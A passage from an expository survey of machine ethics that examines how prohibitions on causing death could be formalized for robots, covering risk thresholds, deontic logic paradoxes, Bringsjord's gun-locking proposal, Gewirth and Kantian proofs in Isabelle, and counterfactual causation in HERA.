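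- Someone dies in at least one of the outcomes that the engineers' model lists for the action.
- The probability that the action causes death is above some threshold.

On the first reading, an action may cause death if this is consistent with what the robot knows. A robot with an empty knowledge base then isn't allowed to do anything, because it can't rule out that any action, even saying good morning, will kill a patient. As it learns more facts, it can prove more actions harmless, so the ban covers fewer of them. But if the facts contradict each other, the robot can prove anything, including that every action is harmless, so the ban no longer forbids any action.

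The result of the second reading depends on which outcomes the engineers think to include in the model. If they model a delivery robot's trips with only two outcomes, "arrives on time" and "arrives late", then no trip counts as one that may cause death. If they add a fatal collision to the possible outcomes of each trip, every trip is forbidden.

The first two readings don't account for how likely the death is. Any car journey could end in a fatal crash, so the first reading bans driving, and the second does too if the model includes crashes. The third also bans driving if its threshold is zero. To permit driving, the engineers have to specify a risk of death above zero that they will accept.

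Suppose the rule limits the risk of causing a death to 1 in 10,000 per act, and a robot performs 10,000 independent acts, each with exactly this risk. The probability that nobody dies is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one death even though every act complied with the rule. To reduce this chance to 1 per cent, the limit would have to be about 1 in a million. But a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, each at that limit, would each day have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one death.

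These figures assume that the risks are independent. If one contaminated batch of tablets could make thousands of acts fatal at once, the chance of at least one death would be lower, but many people would die if that happened. Either way, the expected number of deaths from the robot's 10,000 acts is one.

Whether a robot complies with a limit per act also depends on how the engineers count acts. An errand with a risk of 1 in 1,000 breaks the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the same errand complies if the planning program describes it as twenty steps with a risk of 1 in 20,000 each. A limit on the total risk per month would solve this problem, but then a robot might have to leave a patient without medicine late in the month because its earlier errands had used up the limit.

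### Graded risk in a care robot

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, propose a system with no single cutoff between allowed and forbidden actions. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, it might be true to degree 0.6 that a patient's illness is moderate and to degree 0.4 that it is severe.

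In their case study, a care robot brings a competent adult her medicine and she refuses it. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition, each from 0 to 10. Rules written by hand turn these ratings into a risk of physical harm between 0 and 100 per cent. The robot accepts her decision if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

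Dyoub and Lisi then checked the rules in two ways. For verification, they translated the rules into a Petri net, a type of diagram that shows which rules can trigger which others. They found no gaps, contradictions, loops or duplicates among the twelve rules. For validation, they compared the rules with a reference version they had discussed with medical experts. The comparison showed that the robot did not account for the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine.

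They added this factor and tried two test cases. In one, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the mental condition bad to degree 0.8. The model multiplies the smaller number by the rule's certainty, 0.9, and gets 0.72 for "the risk is high". The experts' version required more than 0.7, so the model passed this case. In the other, "try again later" should have scored above 0.7 but scored only 0.64, so the model still contained a mistake. The rules had passed every structural check even when the factor was missing.

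The graded approach works well here because the robot has a mild option between giving up and insisting. It is less helpful for an action that is either fatal or not. Its percentages come from the paper's rules rather than from counting patients, so they aren't probabilities. A risk level of 40 per cent doesn't mean that 40 out of 100 such patients come to harm, and nobody can use it to calculate the risk of 10,000 acts.

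### Causing death and allowing it

A ban on *performing* deadly actions does not stop the care robot from giving up, which would put its patient at risk. It also leaves Blackson's machine free to ignore the five people on the track. Blackson observes that we could solve the problem of machine ethics by building machines that never act, since they would never perform a wrong action.

If inaction is permitted, as in Weld and Etzioni's design, the robot always has a permissible option. Suppose instead that the ban also covers inaction, and a robot in a burning ward can either carry a patient through the smoke or leave him where he is. If both options are too risky, both are forbidden. But the robot has to do one or the other, so there is no acceptable world, which is a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

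Asimov's First Law does cover inaction, and Bringsjord and colleagues sketched a formula for it:

- For all x, y and p: if x is a robot, y is a human and p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that not p

Here p can be any state of affairs, no matter who or what brings it about. Every robot therefore has a duty to prevent every injury to every human. For example, a hospital robot in Ohio fails in its duty when someone drowns in Norway. Some deontic logics include Kant's law, the principle that whatever is obligatory is possible. If we add it, a single injury that some robot can't prevent contradicts the formula.

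A more sensible rule would require robots to prevent deaths that they know about and can prevent without endangering anyone else. Formalizing it requires predicates for knowledge and ability, and a decision about what counts as inaction. If a robot is squeezing a ventilation bag and stops, it has arguably only ceased to help, but its program may well represent this as an action, "stop".

### The Good Samaritan paradox

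A duty to rescue people causes another problem, because the rule has to describe the people who need rescuing. Arthur Prior published the best-known example in 1958. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, it runs roughly as follows, with h for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "someone has robbed Smith":

1. Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed: O(h and r).
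2. If h and r are both true, then r is true.
3. So, by inheritance, someone ought to have robbed Smith: O(r).

A hospital robot would run into the same problem. If it ought to treat a man whom someone has shot, it follows that someone ought to have shot him, which contradicts any ban on shooting people.

The usual repair is to separate the circumstances from the duty. *The limitations of Standard Deontic Logic*, course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, explains this as a matter of scope, meaning how much of the sentence the operator O applies to. The robbery is a fact and only the help is obligatory, so the right formula is "r and O(h)". Inheritance then can't be used to derive that the robbery is obligatory. Olson and Forbus made the same separation by storing a norm's context separately from the behaviour.

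This repair fails for a version that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. Suppose a night watchman ought to know that Smith is robbing Jones. Nobody can know something false, so if the watchman knows that Smith is robbing Jones, then Smith is robbing Jones. By inheritance, Smith ought to rob Jones. We can't move the robbery outside the duty, because the robbery is what the watchman ought to know about.

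We could say instead that the watchman ought to know *whether* there is a robbery. But there is no robbery in any acceptable world, so in every such world he knows that there is none. It follows that he ought to know there is no robbery even while Smith is emptying the safe.

### Duties that apply after a violation

The watchman's case illustrates a general weakness of standard deontic logic. It describes duties by looking at worlds where everyone behaves acceptably, so it has little to offer once someone has done something wrong. Roderick Chisholm raised this problem in 1963, and Bringsjord and colleagues adapted his example to a hospital. Let s be "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t "Jones tells the patient that he will perform it":

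1. Jones ought to perform the surgery: O(s).
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient: O(if s, then t).
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: if not s, then O(not t).
4. He doesn't perform it: not s.

This situation is ordinary, but lines 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Together, these conclusions contradict the principle that duties never conflict.

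Rewriting the lines doesn't help. If we put line 3 in the form of line 2, as O(if not s, then not t), it follows from line 1 and adds nothing. If we instead put line 2 in the form of line 3, it follows from line 4 and also adds nothing.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged a gap in their method, which makes no provision for situations that are already immoral. People who work with the robots will create such situations.

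Many logicians add a conditional obligation, O(q | p), which means that q is obligatory given p. Suppose the robot ought not to give Anna the tablet, but ought to call a doctor if it does:

- O(not give)
- O(call | give)

To interpret these duties, we rank the possible worlds from best to worst. In the best worlds, Anna never gets the tablet. Among the worlds where she does get it, the best are those where the robot calls a doctor. The two duties don't contradict each other because they concern different sets of worlds.

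The robot must now derive an instruction from the conditional duty. Under factual detachment, O(q) follows from O(q | p) and the fact that p. Under deontic detachment, O(q) follows from O(q | p) and O(p). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepting both without restrictions brings back the contradiction about Jones, so most researchers accept only one. A robot that has given Anna the tablet seems to need factual detachment, because without it the robot never derives an unconditional duty to call the doctor.

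### The gentle-murder paradox

James Forrester's paradox of 1984 makes factual detachment look dangerous. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets it out in steps. Let m be "Smith murders Jones" and g "Smith murders Jones gently":

1. All murder is forbidden: O(not m).
2. A violent murder is worse than a gentle one, so it ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently: O(if m, then g).
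3. So if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently: if m, then O(g).
4. Smith does murder Jones: m.
5. So he ought to murder Jones gently: O(g).
6. A gentle murder is a murder: if g, then m.
7. So, by inheritance, he ought to murder Jones: O(m).
8. This contradicts line 1.

The step from line 2 to line 3 uses a principle that Joaquin calls standard, although it doesn't follow from the three principles of standard deontic logic above. Line 2 is true in that logic only because nobody murders anyone in an acceptable world. But line 3 sounds plausible enough that we can assume it directly, without line 2, and the contradiction remains.

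Forrester suspected that inheritance caused the puzzle. The journal article *Forrester's Paradox* (2010) acknowledges that giving up inheritance would cause problems, quoting his view that standard deontic logic would then be "in a bad way", but argues that the puzzle is much less deep than he thought.

Some philosophers, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, think separating the circumstances from the duty works here too. One way is to treat the murder as an event e and write "Murder(e) and O(Gentle(e))". The murder is now a fact, and only its gentleness is obligatory. This avoids line 7 as long as the same event could have been gentle without being a murder, which isn't obvious if e is a stabbing.

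Joaquin proposes that O should apply to commands, such as "Smith, don't murder Jones", rather than to descriptions of what Smith does. He rejects inheritance for descriptions because "if Amanda's room is dirty, she cleans it" doesn't imply that if her room ought to be dirty, she ought to clean it. This example doesn't refute inheritance in standard deontic logic, where the rule applies only to if-then statements that can be proved by logic alone. The statement about Amanda can't be proved that way, though "if Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones" can, given what the words mean.

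Joaquin says there is no consensus on the right solution. Logicians use such paradoxes to test new systems. For instance, in *Defeasibility applied to Forrester's paradox*, Chingoma and Meyer try a form of reasoning that can retract its conclusions when there are exceptions.

It may be best for a robot to keep the duty conditional. It can store O(g | m) and, if m has happened, look for the best remaining option without deriving O(g). Its designers also have to restrict what counts as a circumstance to events that have already happened or that the robot can no longer prevent. If Smith has only decided to murder Jones, he can still change his mind, and the right advice to him is to stop. A robot that treated its own planned violation as a fact would look for the least bad way to commit it instead of avoiding it.

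### Adding belief, knowledge and intention

Many moral rules depend on what someone knew or wanted. One is the doctrine of double effect, under which a harm may be permissible as an unintended side effect of a sufficient good, but not as the means to it. Standard deontic logic can't express this doctrine because it has no way to represent intentions.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues use a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Besides obligation, it has operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention, each of which takes an agent and a time. For example, K(a, t, p) means that agent a knows at time t that p. The time matters because the doctrine concerns what people intend when they act, not what they intended earlier. The logic also has the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which a program needs to compare an action with all the alternatives.

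Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe a small part of this logic with operators for belief, obligation and goals. All obligations in it are conditional: O(a, t, p, q) means that at time t, agent a ought to do q if p holds. Besides the rules of first-order logic, there are two rules of inference:

- Agents draw conclusions from their beliefs and keep their beliefs as time passes.
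- If an agent believes p, and believes that it ought to do q if p, then it has the goal q.

If the robot believes that Anna is allergic to the tablet, and that it ought to withhold the tablet if she is, it acquires the goal of withholding it. It doesn't acquire this goal if nobody has told it about the allergy.

None of these rules derives one obligation from another, so neither the Good Samaritan paradox nor the gentle-murder paradox arises. The robot can still conclude that it should not kick the dog if it believes that it ought to refrain from an act when the act is a harming, because ordinary subclass rules are enough to show that a kick is a harming.

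The rule about keeping beliefs is riskier. If the robot believes at noon that a gun is unloaded and learns at one o'clock that it is loaded, it holds both beliefs. Engineers can avoid the contradiction by including the time in the fact, as in "the gun is unloaded at noon".

An ordinary first-order theorem prover can draw false conclusions about beliefs because it replaces equals with equals. Suppose Anna is the patient in bed 4, and the robot believes that Anna is allergic but doesn't know which bed she is in. The prover would conclude that the robot believes the patient in bed 4 is allergic. Govindarajulu and colleagues prevent this with a technique they call shadowing, which replaces each statement about beliefs or obligations with a single meaningless symbol so that the prover can't substitute terms inside the statement. If the prover finds no proof, their program applies the special rules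 for beliefs and obligations, adds the results to the premises and runs the prover again. It stops when there is nothing new to add.

In 2019, the researchers had not yet proved that this algorithm is sound, so anyone who relied on its proofs about ethics had to trust the prover as well as the premises.

### A gun that refuses to fire

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose using this logic in weapons. They imagine that the gunman who attacked a Walmart in El Paso had carried a rifle with a built-in AI system. In the car park, the system would have locked the rifle after working out that he was about to kill people and wasn't defending himself.

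To prove this, the system needs a premise about why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that killing an innocent person is wrong because it cuts off any chance that the person will reach their future goals. They define what it means for x to prevent y from achieving a goal by an action:

- x knows that y desires the goal and intends to achieve it.
- x knows that y intends to do something that will achieve it unless x interferes.
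- x knows that the action will block the goal.
- x performs the action.

Preventing another human from achieving their goals is then forbidden unless the doctrine of double effect provides an exception. The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, a gunman is about to shoot innocent people. The program proved in less than a second that he ought not to fire, found no proof of an exception, and locked the gun. In the other, someone shoots the attacker to save four law enforcement officers. The program took three seconds to prove that the gun must stay unlocked. Both times were measured on an ordinary laptop without optimisation. If a gun stayed locked until such a proof was complete, a three-second delay could be dangerous for an officer under fire.

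The simulations show that the logic can distinguish these two cases given the right premises. The definition is less convincing. It requires the killer to know about the victim's goals, so it doesn't cover a man who fires through a closed door without knowing that anyone is behind it. But it does cover a bystander who tackles the gunman, because she knowingly stops him from achieving his goal. She therefore needs an exception under the doctrine of double effect, as the officers do.

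That exception is also only partly formalised. In the version that Bringsjord and colleagues use, one condition is that the agent would rather not be in a situation where the harmful act is necessary. They consider this condition essential, but found it very difficult to formalise and left it for later, so the proof in the second simulation can't have included it.

Missing knowledge can lead a program to allow a wrongful shot or block a justified one. In the first simulation, the gun locks if the program proves that the shot is wrong and fails to prove an exception. If the program lacks a fact about the victim, it can't prove that the shot is wrong, and the gun fires. If it lacks a fact about the attacker, it can't prove that a woman is defending herself, and her gun locks. Bringsjord and colleagues state that the system must at least be able to find out what any person intends at any time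 and whether it is forbidden. The simulations did not include inferring intentions from camera images, which is probably the hardest part of the task.

One objection is that hackers could remove the software. The researchers reply that engineers could build the ethical controls into the hardware. Another objection is that criminals would buy guns from manufacturers who leave the system out, much as the attackers of *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris used smuggled rifles. The researchers reply that AI systems elsewhere in a city full of sensors could notice the weapons on the way and stop the attackers. This may be true, but it would mean monitoring everyone who passes the sensors instead of just controlling the gun.

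They also consider having the system enforce the law instead of ethics, but they prefer ethics, partly because a country's laws may differ wildly from standard Western ethical theories. In such a country, the people who write the premises would overrule the legislature, so getting the premises right matters even more.

Bringsjord and colleagues mention a simpler use of the same idea, a car that shuts down if the driver's blood alcohol is above 0.08 per cent. They point out that drunk drivers killed over 10,000 people in the United States in 2017. This ban seems much easier to implement than the one for guns, because it requires a measurement rather than a proof about anyone's intentions. It also bans an action that only *may* cause death, and it limits blood alcohol instead of the probability of a fatal crash.

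## Deriving the prohibitions from a moral theory

A car that shuts down when its driver is drunk is programmed with a prohibition but not with a reason for it. Olson and Forbus's system likewise includes an axiom against harm but no reason for that axiom.

Some researchers want to derive such bans from a more basic principle. The system could then explain why harm is wrong, and people who disagree could examine the explanation. It could also judge cases that nobody foresaw. Cutting into a willing patient counts as harm in Olson and Forbus's ontology, so someone has to write an exception for surgeons. A system that had the reason for the ban might work out by itself that the ban doesn't apply to surgery.

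The main worry is that such a derivation only moves the prohibition from the conclusion into the premises. Under Hume's law, no valid argument derives what someone ought to do from purely factual premises, so at least one premise must be moral. This is also true of a formal proof, but a formal proof lists every premise, so readers can find the moral ones and ask whether they would accept them if they didn't already believe the conclusion.

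### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive human rights from what it means to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. I act for a purpose, so I consider it good, at least in the sense that it is worth achieving.
2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
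3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that other people should not interfere with them, which means that I claim a right to them.
5. My reason for this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same reason, so I must accept that all agents have this right.

Well-being includes life and health, so the conclusion forbids killing and poisoning people. The argument is about what a rational agent has to accept, not which rights exist. Beyleveld (2012), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, notes that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism". Step 4 is an obvious step to question, because I can badly want others to leave me alone without thinking that they have a duty to do so.

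*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018) encodes Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and uses theorem provers to fill in steps. The encoding uses higher-order logic, in which "for all" can apply to properties and statements as well as to things. Each sentence is a function that takes a speaker's context and a possible world and returns true or false. The context determines who "I" refers to. Conditional obligation is a function that takes two sentences, a duty and a condition, and returns a third. This encoding lets ordinary higher-order provers work with deontic logic, whereas Goertzel's translation lost the concept of permission.

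Three of their axioms, given in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, come from Gewirth:

1. For all a and P: if ActsOnPurpose(a, P), then Good(a, P)
2. For all a, P and M: if Good(a, P) and NeedsForPurpose(a, M, P), then Good(a, M(a))
3. For all a and P: NeedsForPurpose(a, FWB, P)

FWB is the property of having freedom and well-being, and M is any property an agent may need. An agent has a right to M if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with the agent's having M.

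These axioms were not enough for a proof. While working with the provers, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that Gewirth's argument also needed premises he had not stated, including these:

4. For all a and p: if p is possible, then O(p | p is a necessary good for a)
5. For all p: if O(p), then O(p is achievable)
6. For all p: someone interferes with p if and only if p is not achievable

With the additions, Isabelle can check the whole proof in under a second on a standard laptop. A program called Nitpick found a small model in which all the axioms hold, so they are consistent.

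Line 6 is odd, because it implies that somebody is to blame for every incurable disease. But line 4 introduces the moral conclusion. It is the only line that leads from "good" to "ought", which is the step sceptics doubt. In the comments to their source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call line 4 the weakest premise they could come up with.

As written, line 4 implies that everything possible is a necessary good for everyone. In this logic, O(q | p) requires a possible world where p and q are both true. "Necessary good" here means good for the agent in every context, so whether something is a necessary good doesn't vary between worlds. If losing my freedom and well-being were not a necessary good for me, line 4 would still give me a duty to lose them under a condition that is never true, which the logic rules out. Losing them must therefore be a necessary good for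 everyone, and the same steps as in the original proof then give everyone a right to be without freedom and well-being.

The published proof contains a trace of this problem. It assumes that the agent acts on a purpose, but never uses this assumption to derive the right, so it would give an inanimate object the same right. Nitpick's consistency check doesn't reveal the error because the logic allows opposite duties. The fix is probably simple. If line 4 applied only to things that *are* necessary goods for the agent, the proof should still work, and it would then need the premise that the agent acts on a purpose. The moral step from "good" to "ought" would remain, but it would be the step that Gewirth intended.

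The formalization covers the general principle and a few inferences between two agents, X and Y. For example, Y accepts that nobody ought to interfere with X's freedom and well-being. The formalization has no rules about which acts interfere with them, so it can't be used to derive a prohibition on running a generator in a garage. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller planned to build the theory into virtual agents, but they report only the proof.

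### Hooker and Kim's tests of an action plan

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, also start from agency, but they test particular plans. They respond to Michael and Susan Anderson, whose healthcare system learned its principles from ethicists' intuitions and scored each option by how far it satisfied certain duties. Hooker and Kim object that such scores don't protect individuals. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to count as −10,001 for the scoring to rule this out, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

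In their approach, an action plan consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. For example, a thief's plan might be "If I want an item on display and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it." An ethical plan has to pass three tests:

- **Generalization:** the agent can rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons did the same.
- **Autonomy:** the plan does not interfere with other people's ethical plans.
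- **Utility:** no other plan that passes the first two tests would create more expected utility.

They write these tests in quantified modal logic, which combines "for all" with modal operators. If C stands for the reasons and A for the action, agent a's plan is generalizable only if:

- CanBelieve(Possible(C(a) and A(a) and for all x: if C(x), then A(x)))

The thief's plan fails because, if everyone stole in these circumstances, shops would lock up their goods and the thief could no longer get away with it.

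Whether a plan passes depends on how someone describes the reasons for it. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with the boss. If the plan mentions the boss and the traffic, it passes, because few drivers are in that position. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true of the agent's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren to pick up the children, the real reason is that being on time is important, and a plan based on that reason fails.

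The autonomy test compares the conditions of different people's plans. In one example, a machine reports patients who don't take their medicine, and they then lose certain privileges. This interferes with the plans of patients who intend to use those privileges. But if the machine reports only patients who have given informed consent, there is no conflict, because a patient who understands the policy can't coherently plan to consent, skip the medicine and keep the privileges.

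*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) uses logic to derive a "test proposition" from an ethical principle and a plan. The proposition must be true if the plan is ethical, and observation settles whether it is true. For an ambulance driver who plans to use the siren to save time, the test proposition is that a siren would still save time if every ambulance used one on every trip. Data on how drivers respond to sirens could help test this, and a survey of shop owners could help test a plan to steal from a shop. Machine learning is attractive for this step because a trained model can estimate how drivers behave without being used to decide what is right.

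Kim and colleagues accept Hume's law, which says that moral conclusions can't be derived from facts alone. Their moral premise is that reasons are universal, so if my reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone who has them. This is plausible, and it doesn't mention specific actions such as theft. However, the ban on murder comes from the autonomy principle, which is much closer to the conclusion. Kim and colleagues argue that if I violate someone's autonomy, I endorse violations of my own, and so decide both to carry out my plans and not to carry them out. But I can, without contradiction, plan to win a contract and accept that a rival is equally justified in trying to stop me. The principle therefore looks more like a further moral premise than a consequence of universal reasons.

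The autonomy test also handles risk badly. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might avoid a collision, however unlikely that is. Not braking fails because the driver in front can't rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape serious injury. The utility test compares only plans that pass the other two tests, so the car in front would have to brake even if this would very probably kill a whole family in the car behind.

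Hooker and Kim leave the tests for human programmers to apply. They suggest an "ethical blocks world", a toy environment with exactly defined plans, as a next step. Kim and colleagues use logical notation without defining a deductive system, so a theorem prover has no rules to work with. They discuss how engineers might implement the approach but report no working agent.

### Kant's universal-law test

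The generalization test comes from Immanuel Kant's rule that you should act only on a maxim that you can will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) presents a reasoner for Kant's ban on using people merely as means, and calls formalizing the universal-law rule an open problem.

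Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote the rule in Isabelle as an axiom that prohibits any maxim that would no longer achieve its goal if everyone acted on it. Nitpick found a counter-model showing that this axiom does not follow from the underlying deontic logic, so the moral content comes from the axiom. Singh also found that the axiom leads to contradictions for maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", and had to exclude them. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited, assuming that nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it falsely. It also proved that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. But liars can still pass the test by tailoring their maxims, for instance to "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money".

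Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of the maxim to avoid such tailoring, and represents cause and effect explicitly. In one example, Karli wants to murder Jan, a rival candidate, so that she gets a job and can keep it securely. The proof uses two facts about the world:

- Murdering a rival gets you the job securely only if nobody murders you.
- Someone else wants to get the job ahead of Karli.

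It also needs three rules about action and will:

- If you act for a purpose, your action causes that purpose.
- If you will something, you also will everything that follows from it.
- You can't will something and its opposite.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose Karli wills that her maxim is a universal law, so that everyone who wants a job ahead of somebody murders that person.
2. Someone wants the job ahead of Karli, so this person murders her.
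3. Her murder of Jan therefore doesn't get her the job securely.
4. Since this follows from the law she wills, Karli wills that the murder doesn't get her the job securely.
5. But she also wills to act on her own maxim, and so wills that the murder does get her the job securely.
6. This is a contradiction, so the murder is impermissible.

Neither fact is a moral claim, and none of the rules mentions murder. The moral premise is the universal-law rule, under which a maxim is permissible exactly when willing it together with its universal law produces no contradiction. This derivation is the best of the three answers to the worry about hidden conclusions, because someone could accept the rule without having any view about murder.

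But the result then depends heavily on the facts and on Karli's purpose. Without the second fact there is no contradiction, so murdering Jan comes out as permissible. Olson defends this premise by pointing out that Karli can never be certain she has no rivals, but this supports only the weaker claim that she *may* have one. The proof also fails if Karli just wants Jan dead, because killing Jan achieves this even if someone kills Karli afterwards.

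The rules cause problems too. If willing something means willing everything that follows from it, a surgeon wills the patient's pain, and there are no unintended side effects for the doctrine of double effect to excuse. Olson's logic also doesn't represent time. If Karli works hard to get a job, the rules imply that her work causes her to have it, and so that she has it. If the knowledge base records that she doesn't have the job yet, even this maxim becomes contradictory and therefore impermissible. Adding times to the formulas, as Bringsjord and colleagues do, should solve this.

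A second proof, about a false promise to repay money, assumes that people believe such promises only if nobody ever breaks them. Karli's false promise violates this condition by itself, so the contradiction arises without any universal law. A single liar would also make it impermissible to borrow money honestly. Singh's premise that trust breaks down when *everyone* lies is more realistic. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

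Olson's third proof concerns someone who never helps others so as to have more leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody would help anybody. But people need help to stay alive, at least as infants, and only the living can will anything, so Karli must help someone. The proof derives a duty that Olson and Forbus had to assume, but it doesn't establish whether she must help the injured person in front of her.

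A derived ban should handle surgery better than an assumed one. Olson argues that cutting a willing patient to save their life would still work if every surgeon did it, so it is permissible without a special exception. However, cutting an *unwilling* patient might save their life just as well. Since maxims have no place for circumstances, the patient's consent counts only if someone includes it in the description of the action or the purpose.

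Olson wrote the three proofs by hand and does not report running them on a theorem prover or an agent. The logic also takes the maxim as given, so the murder of Jan may pass the test if someone describes it as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

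## When an action counts as causing a harm

The proofs so far use "causes" in their premises without defining it. Olson's logic assumes that an action causes its purpose, and the rules about the generator state which actions may cause poisoning. Other researchers define causation so that a program can work out from a model of the situation whether an action caused a death.

### Flip the action and compare

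An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if, other things equal, the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) use this test in HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for judging actions by several ethical principles.

HERA needs a model of the situation, which a person has to write. The model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, each of which is either true or false. For every consequence, there is an equation that gives the conditions under which it occurs. In the trolley dilemma, a bystander can throw a switch to divert a trolley from five people to one:

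- one_dies := switch
- five_die := not switch

The left side of each equation is true exactly when the right side is. The equations must not be circular, so that the program can start from the chosen action and compute all the consequences one after another.

To find out whether x caused y, the program does the following:

1. It checks that x and y are both true.
2. It makes x false, ignoring any equation for x, and recomputes everything that depends on x.
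3. If y is now false, x was a but-for cause of y.

Suppose the bystander throws the switch and the one person dies. If we make "switch" false, that person lives, so throwing the switch caused the death. The same calculation shows that throwing the switch also caused the five to survive.

The program can also test whether one consequence caused another. To see whether the one person's death caused the five to survive, it makes "one_dies" false but leaves the switch thrown. The trolley still takes the side track and the five still survive, so the death didn't save them.

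### Two sufficient causes of one death

The test gives a strange answer when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two robots inject Anna with a fatal dose at the same moment:

- anna_dies := dose_1 or dose_2

Suppose a woman is given two injections, each containing a lethal dose. She would still die if only one were withheld, so neither is a but-for cause of her death. A rule against causing death that relies on the but-for test therefore forbids neither injection.

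Lindner and colleagues discuss a related case. An overloaded boat with four people on board will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea:

- sinks := not throw
- big_man_dies := throw or sinks
- others_die := sinks

If the crew throws him overboard, he dies. If they don't, the boat sinks and he drowns with the others, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. This verdict is easier to accept than the one about Anna, because nothing the crew does can save him. Still, most people would say the crew killed him, even if the throw left him no worse off.

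HERA's test is a simple part of a theory by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, whose book *Actual Causality* (2016) has more elaborate definitions. Under one of these, we may hold other facts fixed at their actual values while we flip the possible cause. If the crew throws the man overboard, the boat doesn't sink. If we hold this fact fixed and remove the throw, the man lives, so the throw caused his death.

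This doesn't make either of Anna's doses a cause by itself, because the other dose is still enough to kill her. But Halpern also lets several events together count as a cause. Anna lives only if we remove both doses, so the two doses together are the cause, and each is part of it. A ban on causing death would stop the two robots only if it covered being *part* of a cause.

Another option is the NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, by Limarga, Song and colleagues, cites several researchers who have used this test. Anna's first dose was sufficient on its own, so it passes, and so does the second.

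Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia identify causes without asking what would have happened otherwise. They describe trolley cases in the event calculus, a logic for stating which events start or end which conditions. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel write in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that this approach finds causes by simple syntactic means, that is, from the form of the statements. If the rules state that a fatal dose starts the condition "dead", a program that traces Anna's death back through them should find both doses, but its answer depends on how well someone has written the rules.

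### Deaths that a robot allows

HERA represents inaction as an action called "refrain", which appears in none of the equations. If the bystander refrains and the five die, switching "refrain" from true to false changes nothing else in the model, so HERA doesn't count refraining as a cause of their deaths. Lindner and colleagues intend this result. In their models, refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it.

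However, whether letting people die counts as causing their deaths depends on which variables the modeler chooses. HERA's definition also allows a negated statement to be a cause. To test whether "not switch" caused the five deaths, we make it false, which means throwing the switch, and the five survive. So "not switch" caused their deaths and "refrain" did not, although both describe a bystander who stands still.

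Limarga and colleagues unintentionally get the opposite result. In their example, a robot in a burning building can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department. One of their principles, No New Harm, is meant to forbid only harm that the robot actively causes. In the formal version, a plan fails if it ends with a harm that wasn't there at the start and that another available plan would have avoided. The employees get injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, so any plan that starts with something else fails, even though the fire causes the injuries. This happens because the formula compares the end of the plan with its beginning, so it includes harm that the robot didn't cause.

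### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect also needs a test for causation, because it treats harmful means and harmful side effects differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence provided they don't intend to kill. Martin Mose Bentzen, one of HERA's developers, proposed a formal version of it in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016).

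In HERA, each action and consequence has a utility, a number that is positive if it is good and negative if it is bad. The model also states which consequences the agent intends. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral, so its utility is at least 0.
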